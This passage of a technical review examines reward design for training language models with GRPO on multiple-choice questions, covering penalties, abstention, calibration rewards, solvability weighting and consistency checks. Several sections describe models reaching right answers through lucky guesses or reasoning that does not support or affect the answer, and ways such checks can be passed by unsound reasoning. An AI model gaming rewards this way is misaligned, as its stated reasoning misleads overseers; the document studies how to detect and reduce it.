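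$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\bar r + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}}$$

Subtracting the average removes the shift $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale $a$. If two of eight rollouts are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is zero, a third of a point or ten points.

Negative marking works on students because they can leave a question blank. A model that must pick a letter has no such alternative.

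Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the scale $a = n/(n-1)$ remains. It is 2 for two options, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten. If a dataset mixes questions with different numbers of options, negative marking would enlarge the updates most on the questions that are easiest to guess.

### What a third outcome changes

Penalties start to matter when a response can be neither right nor wrong. In Med-RLVR, the third outcome was a response in the wrong format, which received a one-point penalty. When Zhang and colleagues also penalised wrong answers, the model did slightly worse and more often revealed its answer at the start of its reasoning.

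The penalty may not have helped because it barely changed the model's incentive to be right. In a group of eight responses with four right, three wrong and one badly laid out, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would give GRPO advantages of 0.90, −0.54 and −1.98. If wrong answers also earned −1, the advantages would be 1, −1 and −1. The model would then have no incentive to lay out a wrong answer properly, and it still could not decline to guess. This does not explain the extra giveaways. Zhang and colleagues used PPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the wider gap between rewards for right and wrong answers may have contributed to the giveaways by making the drift penalty count for less.

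"I don't know" is a more useful third outcome. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who bluff in exams. Under the usual grading, "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. *TruthRL* (2025) gives the simplest case under GRPO, a group with one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn the same reward, the group produces no update. If the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1, the abstention gets a positive advantage.

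The size of the penalty determines when guessing pays. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the model's answer is right, and $w$ the cost of a wrong answer. Abstaining earns 0, and answering earns $\mu - w(1-\mu)$ on average. Answering is therefore worthwhile when

$$\mu > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

To make a model answer only when it is more than $t$ confident, the trainer sets this threshold equal to $t$ and solves for the penalty:

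$$w = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Answer only above | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The top row of this table is the exam rule for four options. Under this rule, blind guessing earns nothing on average, but a model that has ruled out two of the options still gains an average of a third of a point per guess. A penalty of 1 removes that gain, but it also makes abstaining the better choice on any question where the model's honest reasoning succeeds less than half of the time.

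### Abstention on medical questions

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested this on four-option questions from MedMCQA, with "I don't know" as a fifth choice. They trained two small models with GRPO on about 8,000 questions. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and the reward for abstaining varied between runs. If abstaining earns $r_{\text{abs}}$, answering pays above a confidence of $(1 + r_{\text{abs}})/2$. The shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in per cent, were:

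| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The run with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining is equivalent to the exam rule. Adding 0.5 to its three rewards and dividing by 1.5 gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1/3 for a wrong answer, and such changes don't affect GRPO training. Both models stopped abstaining entirely, which the rule encourages.

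Higher rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers, but also right ones. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3% and its right answers from 65.4% to 48.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 71% to 82%. With a reward of 0, it gave as many wrong answers as before training and about ten percentage points fewer right ones. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

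The same method failed on free-form mathematics for a different reason. The untrained Granite model abstained on only 0.03% of those problems, and GRPO cannot reinforce a response that never appears among the rollouts. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on medical questions, 30% of which had "I don't know" as the target answer. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, and right answers fell from 50% to 35%.

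### How abstention can take over

Abstaining on every question, as Granite did at a reward of 0.3, is hard to justify as caution. The model had answered almost half of the questions correctly before training and was probably more than 65% likely to be right on some of them. *KARL* (2026) also describes such a collapse under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Learning stops once every rollout in a group abstains.

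Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how this happens. Let $u$ be the probability that the model answers at all. A small change in the model's internal score for answering changes its expected reward in proportion to

$$u(1-u)\,\bigl[\mu - w(1-\mu)\bigr]$$

The whole expression is close to zero when $u$ is close to zero, so a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no signal to start again, even on questions it would get right. Trainers often use a KL penalty to pull a model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull contains the same factor $u(1-u)$, so it also weakens as $u$ approaches zero.

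The slide can begin only if answering every question loses points on average, meaning the model's average accuracy is below the threshold $t$. The hard questions then reduce the model's general tendency to answer, and it stops answering the easy ones too because the same weights govern both. The results on medical questions fit this condition surprisingly well. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% right, and it abstained on most questions at thresholds of 50% and 65% but not at 25% or 37.5%. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above its highest threshold, and kept answering more than half of the questions.

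Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000. The researchers chose a training mix in which answering everything would lose points, so a set of mostly easy questions should be safer.

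The invariance proof applies to each GRPO group separately, so even with three possible outcomes, the size of the penalty has no effect in a group that contains only two of them. If seven rollouts abstain and one answers, the lone answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. When answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 82%, would then train the model to answer anything it gets right more than half of the time. Dr. GRPO keeps the intended threshold, but neither it nor discarding uniform groups and sampling new ones prevents the collapse.

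Some projects adjust the reward or the update instead of using one fixed penalty. *TIAR* (2026) ties the reward for abstaining to the group's success rate, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses would raise that rate and so make the reward for abstaining lower than it should be. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), UCPO updates the model only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This excludes groups in which abstaining scores best only because every attempt failed.

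Rewarding abstention does not always lead to over-abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an admission of uncertainty the same reward as a right answer, so a model that maximizes expected reward should abstain whenever it has any doubt. But with a moderate KL penalty, Qwen3-8B kept its original accuracy when it had to answer, and it mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. This result does not directly contradict the theory of Che and colleagues, which covers a different reward, but it is a reason not to treat the collapse they describe as the normal outcome.

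### Scoring the model's confidence

A trainer can avoid these problems by making the model answer every question and also state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states a confidence $\hat\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, its reward is

$$r_i^{\text{RLCR}} = r_i - (\hat\mu_i - r_i)^2$$

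The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. An answer reported with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. A blind guess reported with 25% confidence earns 0.44 if right and −0.06 if wrong.

The best policy is to state the true probability. If an answer is right with probability $\mu$, the expected Brier score is $\mu(1-\hat\mu)^2 + (1-\mu)\hat\mu^2$. Its derivative with respect to $\hat\mu$ is $2(\hat\mu - \mu)$, so the score is lowest at $\hat\mu = \mu$. The expected reward is then

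$$\mu - \mu(1-\mu) = \mu^2$$

This still rises with $\mu$, so deliberately bad answers don't earn more reward. It also lowers the average reward for guessing. A blind guess among four options earns 0.06 on average, down from 0.25 under the ordinary reward, and a guess between two options earns 0.25, down from 0.50. An answer that is certain to be right still earns 1.

The effect on the update depends on the algorithm. If every rollout in a group states the same confidence $\hat\mu$, the reward for a right answer is $2\hat\mu$ higher than for a wrong one. GRPO's normalization cancels the size of this gap, because the group again has only two distinct rewards. Dr. GRPO keeps it, so updates are half the normal size for honest guesses at 25% confidence and 1.8 times the normal size for answers at 90% confidence.

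Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a modified GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of free-form questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. After ordinary training, the model was right 63.0% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had always stated full confidence. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. On six other datasets, accuracy was 56.2% with RLCR and 53.9% after ordinary training, and calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 after ordinary training.

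The results after training on mathematics were less favourable. RLCR was almost as accurate on mathematics as ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but it was less accurate on other subjects (50.9% against 52.5%). A variant that first learned to write about its uncertainty by imitating another model had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

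Che and colleagues recommend the same general approach, with more weight on correctness. In RLCR, the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is $2\hat\mu$, so a model that states zero confidence earns nothing extra for being right. They doubled the reward for correctness, so that a right answer earns more even at zero confidence, and applied the confidence threshold only after training. With this reward, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activations with a small added component, so the result may not carry over to confidence stated in words.

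A supervisor can use a confidence score, unlike the ordinary reward, to identify which answers were guesses, but not to check whether the reasoning is sound. For example, a model that is 95% sure of nitrofurantoin because the other options look wrong is well calibrated if such answers are right 95% of the time. In *RL-ARC* (2026), the model also reports its confidence in its reasoning. Damani and colleagues trained on free-form questions, so the effect of confidence rewards on lucky guesses in multiple-choice training remains untested.

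### Giving less weight to questions the model cannot solve

In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Raphael Schumann and Stefan Riezler change how much each question counts but keep the reward the same. They call a question solvable if the model's true success rate on it is higher than blind guessing would give. The true rate can't be observed, but a group of rollouts provides evidence about it.

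They start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ of $G$ rollouts are right, the probabilities of the different rates follow a Beta distribution, and the chance that the question is solvable is the part of that distribution above $1/n$:

$$p_{\text{solvable}} = P\!\left(\mu > \tfrac{1}{n}\right) = \int_{1/n}^{1} \text{Beta}(\mu;\; 1+k,\; 1+G-k)\, d\mu$$

This integral equals the probability that $G+1$ blind guesses would include at most $k$ right ones. With 32 rollouts and five options, blind guessing produces 6.4 right answers on average. One right answer is far below that average, so the question is almost certainly not solvable. With ten right answers, the question is 95% likely to be solvable.

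Schumann and Riezler then asked which questions a model learns most from. They sampled 32 responses per question from Llama2 7B and sorted the questions by the number of right answers. From each level they took 2,000 questions with one right response each, fine-tuned the model on them and measured the gain in accuracy. They repeated this five times on each of three multiple-choice sets, including MedMCQA. The gain rose steeply as questions went from nearly hopeless to moderately hard, and then declined steadily as they became easy. A simple product matched the curve well:

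$$\text{learning potential} = \left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right) p_{\text{solvable}}$$

The term in brackets is the share of wrong answers, which stands for how much the model still has to learn from the question. It is also exactly the advantage that Dr. GRPO gives a right answer. Schumann and Riezler therefore only had to multiply each Dr. GRPO advantage by the solvability:

$$A_i^{\text{MCQ-DrGRPO}} = p_{\text{solvable}}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

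For 32 rollouts and five options, a right answer gets these advantages:

| Right answers | Solvable | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 5.57 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8% | 3.11 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 50% | 2.08 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 95% | 1.48 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 | over 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weighted version gives almost no weight to a lone correct answer, the kind most likely to be a lucky guess, and the most weight when there are ten correct answers. The weight multiplies the advantage rather than the reward, so it would also remain in effect after GRPO's normalisation.

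The method removes less luck than the top row of the table suggests. If a model guesses blindly on a five-option question, the number of right answers in 32 rollouts varies around 6.4, and the question keeps about 54% of its weight on average. Smaller groups make guessing even harder to distinguish from knowledge. A four-option question with one right answer in eight rollouts still has a solvability of 30%. The method also can't detect guessing after elimination. A model that rules out three of five options and guesses between the other two is right about 16 times in 32, so the question gets full weight.

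### What the weighting achieved

Schumann and Riezler trained Llama3 1B on AQuA, a set of five-option mathematics questions, with 32 rollouts per question. They also tested it on multiple-choice versions of MATH and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning behind right answers was sound. Averaged over three runs, process accuracy in per cent was:

| Test | Untrained | Dr. GRPO | Weighted |
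|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 47.0 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| MATH | 45.7 | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 66.0 | 71.2 | 73.5 |

Answer accuracy hardly depended on the method:

| Test | Untrained | Dr. GRPO | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.9 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| MATH | 45.1 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The MATH rows show that answer accuracy can be misleading. Ordinary training raised it by 17 points, but the share of right answers with sound reasoning barely changed. Multiplying the two measures suggests that right answers with unsound reasoning rose from about 24% of all responses to 34%. With the weighting they rose to 31%, so the method slowed their growth on this test but did not stop it.

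In a second experiment, Aya 8B, a model that reads images, guessed where or when photographs were taken. Process accuracy was again higher with the weighting, by 1.3 to 5.0 points. Across both experiments, it was higher with the weighting in all seven comparisons.

Single comparisons are weak evidence because each model's process accuracy is measured on 200 questions. A share near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, almost as large as the improvement on MATH. Schumann and Riezler report statistically significant results across all datasets combined (p = 0.008 for the mathematics tests), but their test accounts for variation between training runs, not for the choice of questions. The judge looks reliable for mathematics. It agreed with people on 97% of 200 solutions to school problems and was stricter than they were on the other six. Schumann and Riezler checked it against human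 verdicts and on deliberately corrupted solutions, but both checks used mathematics, so its reliability on photographs is less certain.

The weighted model was also less likely to get at least one right answer in four attempts (Pass@4). Schumann and Riezler interpret this as trading variety for consistency. Because Pass@4 also counts lucky answers, it cannot show whether the model lost real alternative solutions or only lucky guesses.

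The advantage in process accuracy grew with the number of rollouts, as expected if larger groups give a more reliable sign of which questions the model cannot solve. These results all come from models with one and eight billion parameters. Larger models would solve more of the questions, so the weighting would have less effect on the same data.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a trainer knows how often the checker is wrong, correcting the reward directly may seem simpler. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that it accepts a bad response with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a good one with probability $\rho^-$. A response whose true reward is $r^*$ then receives on average

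$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

They prove that, under a KL penalty, such errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, however long it continues. Solving the equation for $r^*$ gives an estimate of the true reward that is right on average:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

For blind guesses on $n$ options, $\rho^+ = 1/n$ and $\rho^- = 0$. The corrected reward is then 1 for a right answer and $-1/(n-1)$ for a wrong one, which is the same as the exam rule. This only shifts and scales the original reward, so GRPO cancels it. Gupta and Joshi note that this is why the published methods apply their corrections after group normalisation. Such a correction can change how much a question counts, but it still treats every right answer in a group alike, so it cannot separate a lucky guess from a sound argument.

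Dr. GRPO keeps the correction's scale, so the correction enlarges updates on questions that are easy to guess. This makes up for their weaker signal but also increases the noise. Schumann and Riezler's weighting does the opposite, shrinking updates on questions where guessing seems likely. When training data is limited, reducing the noise seems the better choice.

Corrections can help with other checker errors. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples, and correcting for those rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. Their formula assumes that every bad response has the same chance of being accepted, but a model that rules out some options is more likely to guess correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed even with the true error rates when the wrong labels followed the model's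 own typical mistakes. Nobody has tested either method on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

### Filtering by success rate

A trainer can get some of the benefit of solvability weighting by dropping questions the model rarely gets right. The cutoff success rate has to depend on the number of options, since 25% is above chance on a ten-option question but no better than chance on a four-option one.

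With 32 rollouts and five options, a filter might keep only questions with at least ten right answers. This would remove 91% of the questions on which the model guesses blindly. It would also remove 23% of those on which the model reasons soundly in a fifth of its rollouts and guesses in the rest, which are among the questions it could learn most from. The weighting gives a doubtful question less weight instead of removing it. It also updates the estimate each time the question comes up, using rollouts that training needs anyway, whereas a filter applied once before training goes out of date as the model improves.

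The fine-tuning experiment with Llama2 7B supports both approaches, since nearly hopeless questions taught the model little. Schumann and Riezler compared their weighting only with ordinary Dr. GRPO, so it is unknown how much it would improve on a well-chosen filter. A filter is easier to add to an existing program and saves the computation that hopeless questions would use. It is a sensible first step when groups are small, because eight rollouts give the weighting little information, while a trainer can sample more rollouts for the filter once, before training.

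Neither method can detect option exploitation while it uses $1/n$ as the success rate for guessing. A trainer could replace $1/n$ with the model's success rate on the same question when it answers without writing any reasoning. If that rate is 50%, 16 right answers out of 32 would give a solvability of 50% instead of almost 100%. The change requires one extra measurement per question, but no published experiment has tested it. It would also lower the weight of questions that the model partly remembers, which may be a drawback in subjects such as medicine, where recall is part of the skill.

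## Checking that the answer follows from the reasoning

The changes to the reward described so far don't take into account the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. A consistency check tests whether the answer follows from that reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is true.

Suppose the model answers E, nitrofurantoin, for the pregnant patient. The check fails if the model's reasoning supports ampicillin, because the answer does not follow from it. If the reasoning instead relies on the false claim that no other antibiotic works against bladder infections, the check passes, because the answer still follows from that claim.

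A guess after some general remarks is harder to classify, because the remarks neither support E nor contradict it. Under the judge prompt in *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), a study of reasoning about audio, a response fails only if the reasoning contradicts the answer or breaks off, so the guess would pass. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also counts reasoning that reaches no conclusion as inconsistent. CORA's stricter rule is better for catching lucky guesses.

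### Asking the model twice

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, designed a check specifically for multiple choice. Their method, ACRE, adds a second answer to every rollout:

1. The model reads the question, writes its reasoning and picks an option.
2. The program keeps the reasoning and shuffles the options.
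3. The model reads the question again with the shuffled options and its old reasoning, and picks an option without writing anything new.
4. The program compares both choices with each other and with the key, and adds a bonus to the ordinary reward.

Shuffling is used here to test a single rollout, not to prepare the data. The table gives the bonus for each case and the total, counting one point for a right first answer and leaving out small terms for format and length:

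| First choice | Second choice | Bonus | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 | The text explains why nitrofurantoin suits a bladder infection at 22 weeks, and the model picks it twice. |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 | The text makes general remarks. The model guesses nitrofurantoin, then ampicillin. |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | The text argues for nitrofurantoin, but the model writes D by mistake. The second time it picks correctly. |
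| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 | The text argues for ampicillin, and the model picks it twice. |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 | The text makes general remarks. The model guesses ceftriaxone, then doxycycline. |

These values hardly penalise lucky guesses. In a group of four responses with totals of 2, 1.9, 0 and 0, the sound argument gets an advantage of 1.05 and the lucky guess gets 0.95. The bonus has a much larger effect on a sound argument that ends in the wrong letter, which gets 0.9 instead of the 0 it would get in ordinary training.

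Huang and colleagues tried other values and measured accuracy on MMVU, a set of video questions that require specialist knowledge. The bonus for cases where the choices disagreed and one was right worked best at 0.9, which gave 65.6%, compared with 64.5% at 1, 63.7% at 0.8 and 63.8% at 0.7. The best bonus for repeating a wrong answer was 0.3. Every setting beat plain GRPO's 60.8%, but the differences between settings are small and follow no clear trend, so they may be mostly noise.

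### What ACRE changed

The experiments started from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already learned to write out reasoning by supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues trained it on 9,200 questions about images and videos, once with plain GRPO and once with ACRE. They measured consistency in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer agreed with the reasoning. In the second, the model picked again from shuffled options with its reasoning fixed, and they counted how often it made the same choice. The results in per cent were:

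| Measure | Test | Before RLVR | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | MathVista | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Judge | MMVU | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Shuffling | MMVU | 31.4 | 49.8 | 74.6 |
| Shuffling | VideoMME | 12.5 | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Shuffling | TempCompass | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.3 |

Plain GRPO lowered consistency by the first measure and raised it by the second, so a claim about "consistency" depends on which measure it refers to. The fall on MMVU was modest, and ACRE ended only half a point above the starting model. People who checked 50 MMVU responses per model found 86%, 82% and 86% consistent, a difference of two responses.

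The shuffling rates before RLVR are strangely low. A model choosing at random from four options would repeat its first choice 25% of the time, so a rate of 5.9% suggests a systematic error. Huang and colleagues attribute it to reasoning that ends with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C is a different option, so a model that follows the letter does not repeat its first choice.

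ACRE's average accuracy was 2.2 points higher than plain GRPO's on three video tests and 1.5 points higher on two mathematics tests. Nearly three quarters of the video gain came from MMVU, which Huang and colleagues also used to compare bonus values. The gains on the other two video tests were 0.3 and 1.5 points.

They also examined Video-R1-7B, which another team had trained with GRPO on a much larger dataset. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a right answer. The model scored 62.9%, so about half of its wrong answers followed correct reasoning, and about 4% of its right answers followed wrong reasoning. ACRE's benefit may therefore come mostly from no longer penalizing correct reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. The 2.5% can't be taken as the rate of lucky guesses, because the count could miss a guess with an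 argument written to match it.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likely

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, avoid asking for a second answer. They keep a reference model, a copy of the trained model that changes slowly, and calculate how probable it finds the answer after reading the question and the reasoning:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{i,t} \mid q, O, c_i, a_{i,<t})$$

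The score $p_i$ is the average probability of the tokens in a rollout's answer. Only rollouts with correct answers can earn a bonus, so that consistent but wrong responses get nothing extra. The program caps each $p_i$ at 0.95 and averages the capped scores over the correct rollouts in the group. A correct rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 if its score is above that average minus 0.01.

Suppose three rollouts in a group of eight are right, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40, and the other five are wrong. After capping, the average of the three probabilities is 0.75, so the first two rollouts each earn a total reward of 1.5 and the third earns 1. The advantages are 1.51 for each of the first two and 0.76 for the third, so training still reinforces the unsupported answer, but about half as strongly as the other two.

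The bonus has a larger effect when every answer is right and plain GRPO would produce no update. If five of eight right rollouts get the bonus, those five each have an advantage of 0.77 and the other three each have −1.29.

Chen, Ge and colleagues tested the method on first-person videos, using multiple-choice questions in which the model must choose the next action. One response printed in the 2026 conference version of *GRPO-CARE* is a clear false positive. The model reasons that the golfer should move the ball to the tee, but then correctly answers "hit ball with club".

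The table gives accuracy on the hardest level of the test and the share of responses that GPT-4.1 judged consistent, both in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Bonus proportional to $p_i$ | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| Bonus if a regenerated answer is right | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 53.4 | 82.4 |

The last three methods also drop the KL penalty. Dropping it accounts for about half of GRPO-CARE's 24.5-point gain in consistency and two thirds of its 6.7-point gain in accuracy, so the bonus contributed less than the full gains suggest. The fourth method, in which the reference model answers again from the reasoning, is the closest to ACRE. It gave the most consistent responses but lower accuracy than training without a bonus, which Chen, Ge and colleagues attribute to the randomness of sampling a new answer.

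### Using a judge or a classifier

Another model can also read the reasoning and decide whether the answer follows. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained on multiple-choice questions about the positions of objects in images. Under plain GRPO, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, while the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. Huang and colleagues found a far smaller deterioration.

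Their remedy uses a judge with 30 billion parameters during training and sets a target of 95% consistency among right answers. The weight on consistency rises when a batch falls short of the target and falls when the batch meets it. Like GRPO-CARE, the method excludes wrong answers from the consistency target, since a model could otherwise meet it by giving wrong answers that follow from its reasoning. With this constraint alone, inconsistency fell to 0.5% and accuracy reached 66.2%. With further rewards for describing the image accurately, inconsistency was 1.7% and accuracy was 67.2%.

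How the rewards are combined also matters. If a program adds them before GRPO's normalisation, the consistency reward can dominate late in training, when most answers in a group are right and only the consistency scores still differ. Kancheti et al. and Cao et al. therefore normalise each reward separately and then add the advantages. When Cao et al. did not normalise the rewards separately, inconsistency on one test fell to 1.2%, but accuracy was 76.1% instead of 78.2%.

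Cao and colleagues replace the judge with a small text classifier trained on about 72,000 responses labelled by GPT-5. It matched GPT-5's labels on 87% of new responses, but only 81% in mathematics. Before they used the classifier, 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses to visual puzzles reached a right answer that the reasoning did not support, while 3.6% were inconsistent and wrong. Most inconsistent responses on these puzzles were therefore false positives, unlike on MMVU. With the classifier, false positives fell to 2.9% of responses. Results for smaller models were mixed. On one mathematics test, a 2-billion-parameter model's rate of inconsistent responses rose from 47.0% to 54.8%.

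*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no judge. It alters the image slightly, cuts the reasoning off partway and has the model finish it several times. If the new answers disagree, the rollout gets less weight. Accuracy on six benchmarks rose by up to 7.7 points. In principle, the method should detect a model that eliminates all but two options and then guesses, because its answers would vary, but it should miss a model that always picks the longest option.

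### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

A consistent argument may have played no part in the model's choice. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) separately measure whether the argument affected the choice and whether a reader could use it.

Their first measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests what answer a reader can recover from the reasoning. The program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then derives an answer from the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because reasoning with missing steps can still pass.

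The second, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests the model itself. The program cuts the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and makes the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of the original answer at that point, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability of E is 20% during the first half of the reasoning and 95% during the second. With base-2 logarithms, CIR is about 0.24. If the probability is already 93% before the model writes anything and ends at 95%, CIR is close to 0 because the reasoning barely changed the probability.

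Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of task from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes small sudokus, matrix operations and geometry. They favoured tasks with many possible answers, where a blind guess is less likely to be right than in multiple choice. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

On many tasks, the model did not need its reasoning. Where both measures ended below 0.15, training it to answer directly gave similar accuracy to training it with reasoning. Where either measure ended higher, accuracy was 18 points higher with reasoning. In an extreme case, a Llama model's entire reasoning on a number puzzle was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt. Switching to Dr. GRPO made little difference.

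Results were better on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This suggests that answer-only training improves reasoning when the model needs reasoning to find the answer, but many multiple-choice questions can be answered without it.

Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to fine-tune the model, before RLVR, on reasoning written by a stronger model. On eight tasks with very low scores, fine-tuning on 64 examples raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50%.

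The other remedy adds SR or CIR to the ordinary reward. Each reward generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same. A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers also removed paraphrases of the question. The CIR reward goes up if the model gets worse at answering early, even when its reasoning has not improved.

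### What the checks cost

| Check | Extra work for each rollout |
|---|---|
| ACRE | One more choice of option |
| GRPO-CARE | Probability of the answer under the reference model, for right answers only |
| Faithful GRPO | One call to a 30-billion-parameter judge for consistency |
| CORA | One pass through a small classifier |
| SR reward | Two calls to GPT-4o-mini |
| CIR reward | Answer probabilities at about ten points in the reasoning |

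ACRE increased training time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours. The model has to reread its reasoning but writes only an answer, and Huang and colleagues could have saved more time by reusing stored computation from the first pass. GRPO-CARE should add little computation to a standard run, since GRPO with a KL penalty already runs a reference model over every rollout. The SR reward is the hardest to use in practice. Yu and colleagues cut the number of rollouts from eight to four to limit computation, and lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

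### How unsound reasoning can pass

Reasoning that names a letter distorts a shuffling test, as the low rates before RLVR suggest, but a trainer can delete the letter before asking for the second answer. If general remarks end with "so nitrofurantoin is the best choice", however, the model only has to find "nitrofurantoin" in the new list. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given a finished chain of reasoning tend to read off the stated answer instead of retracing the steps. A lucky guess that the model states in words could therefore earn the full bonus from ACRE, and probably from GRPO-CARE too. Deleting the answer from the reasoning, as the SR measure does, prevents most of this, although an exact-match search would miss a brand name.

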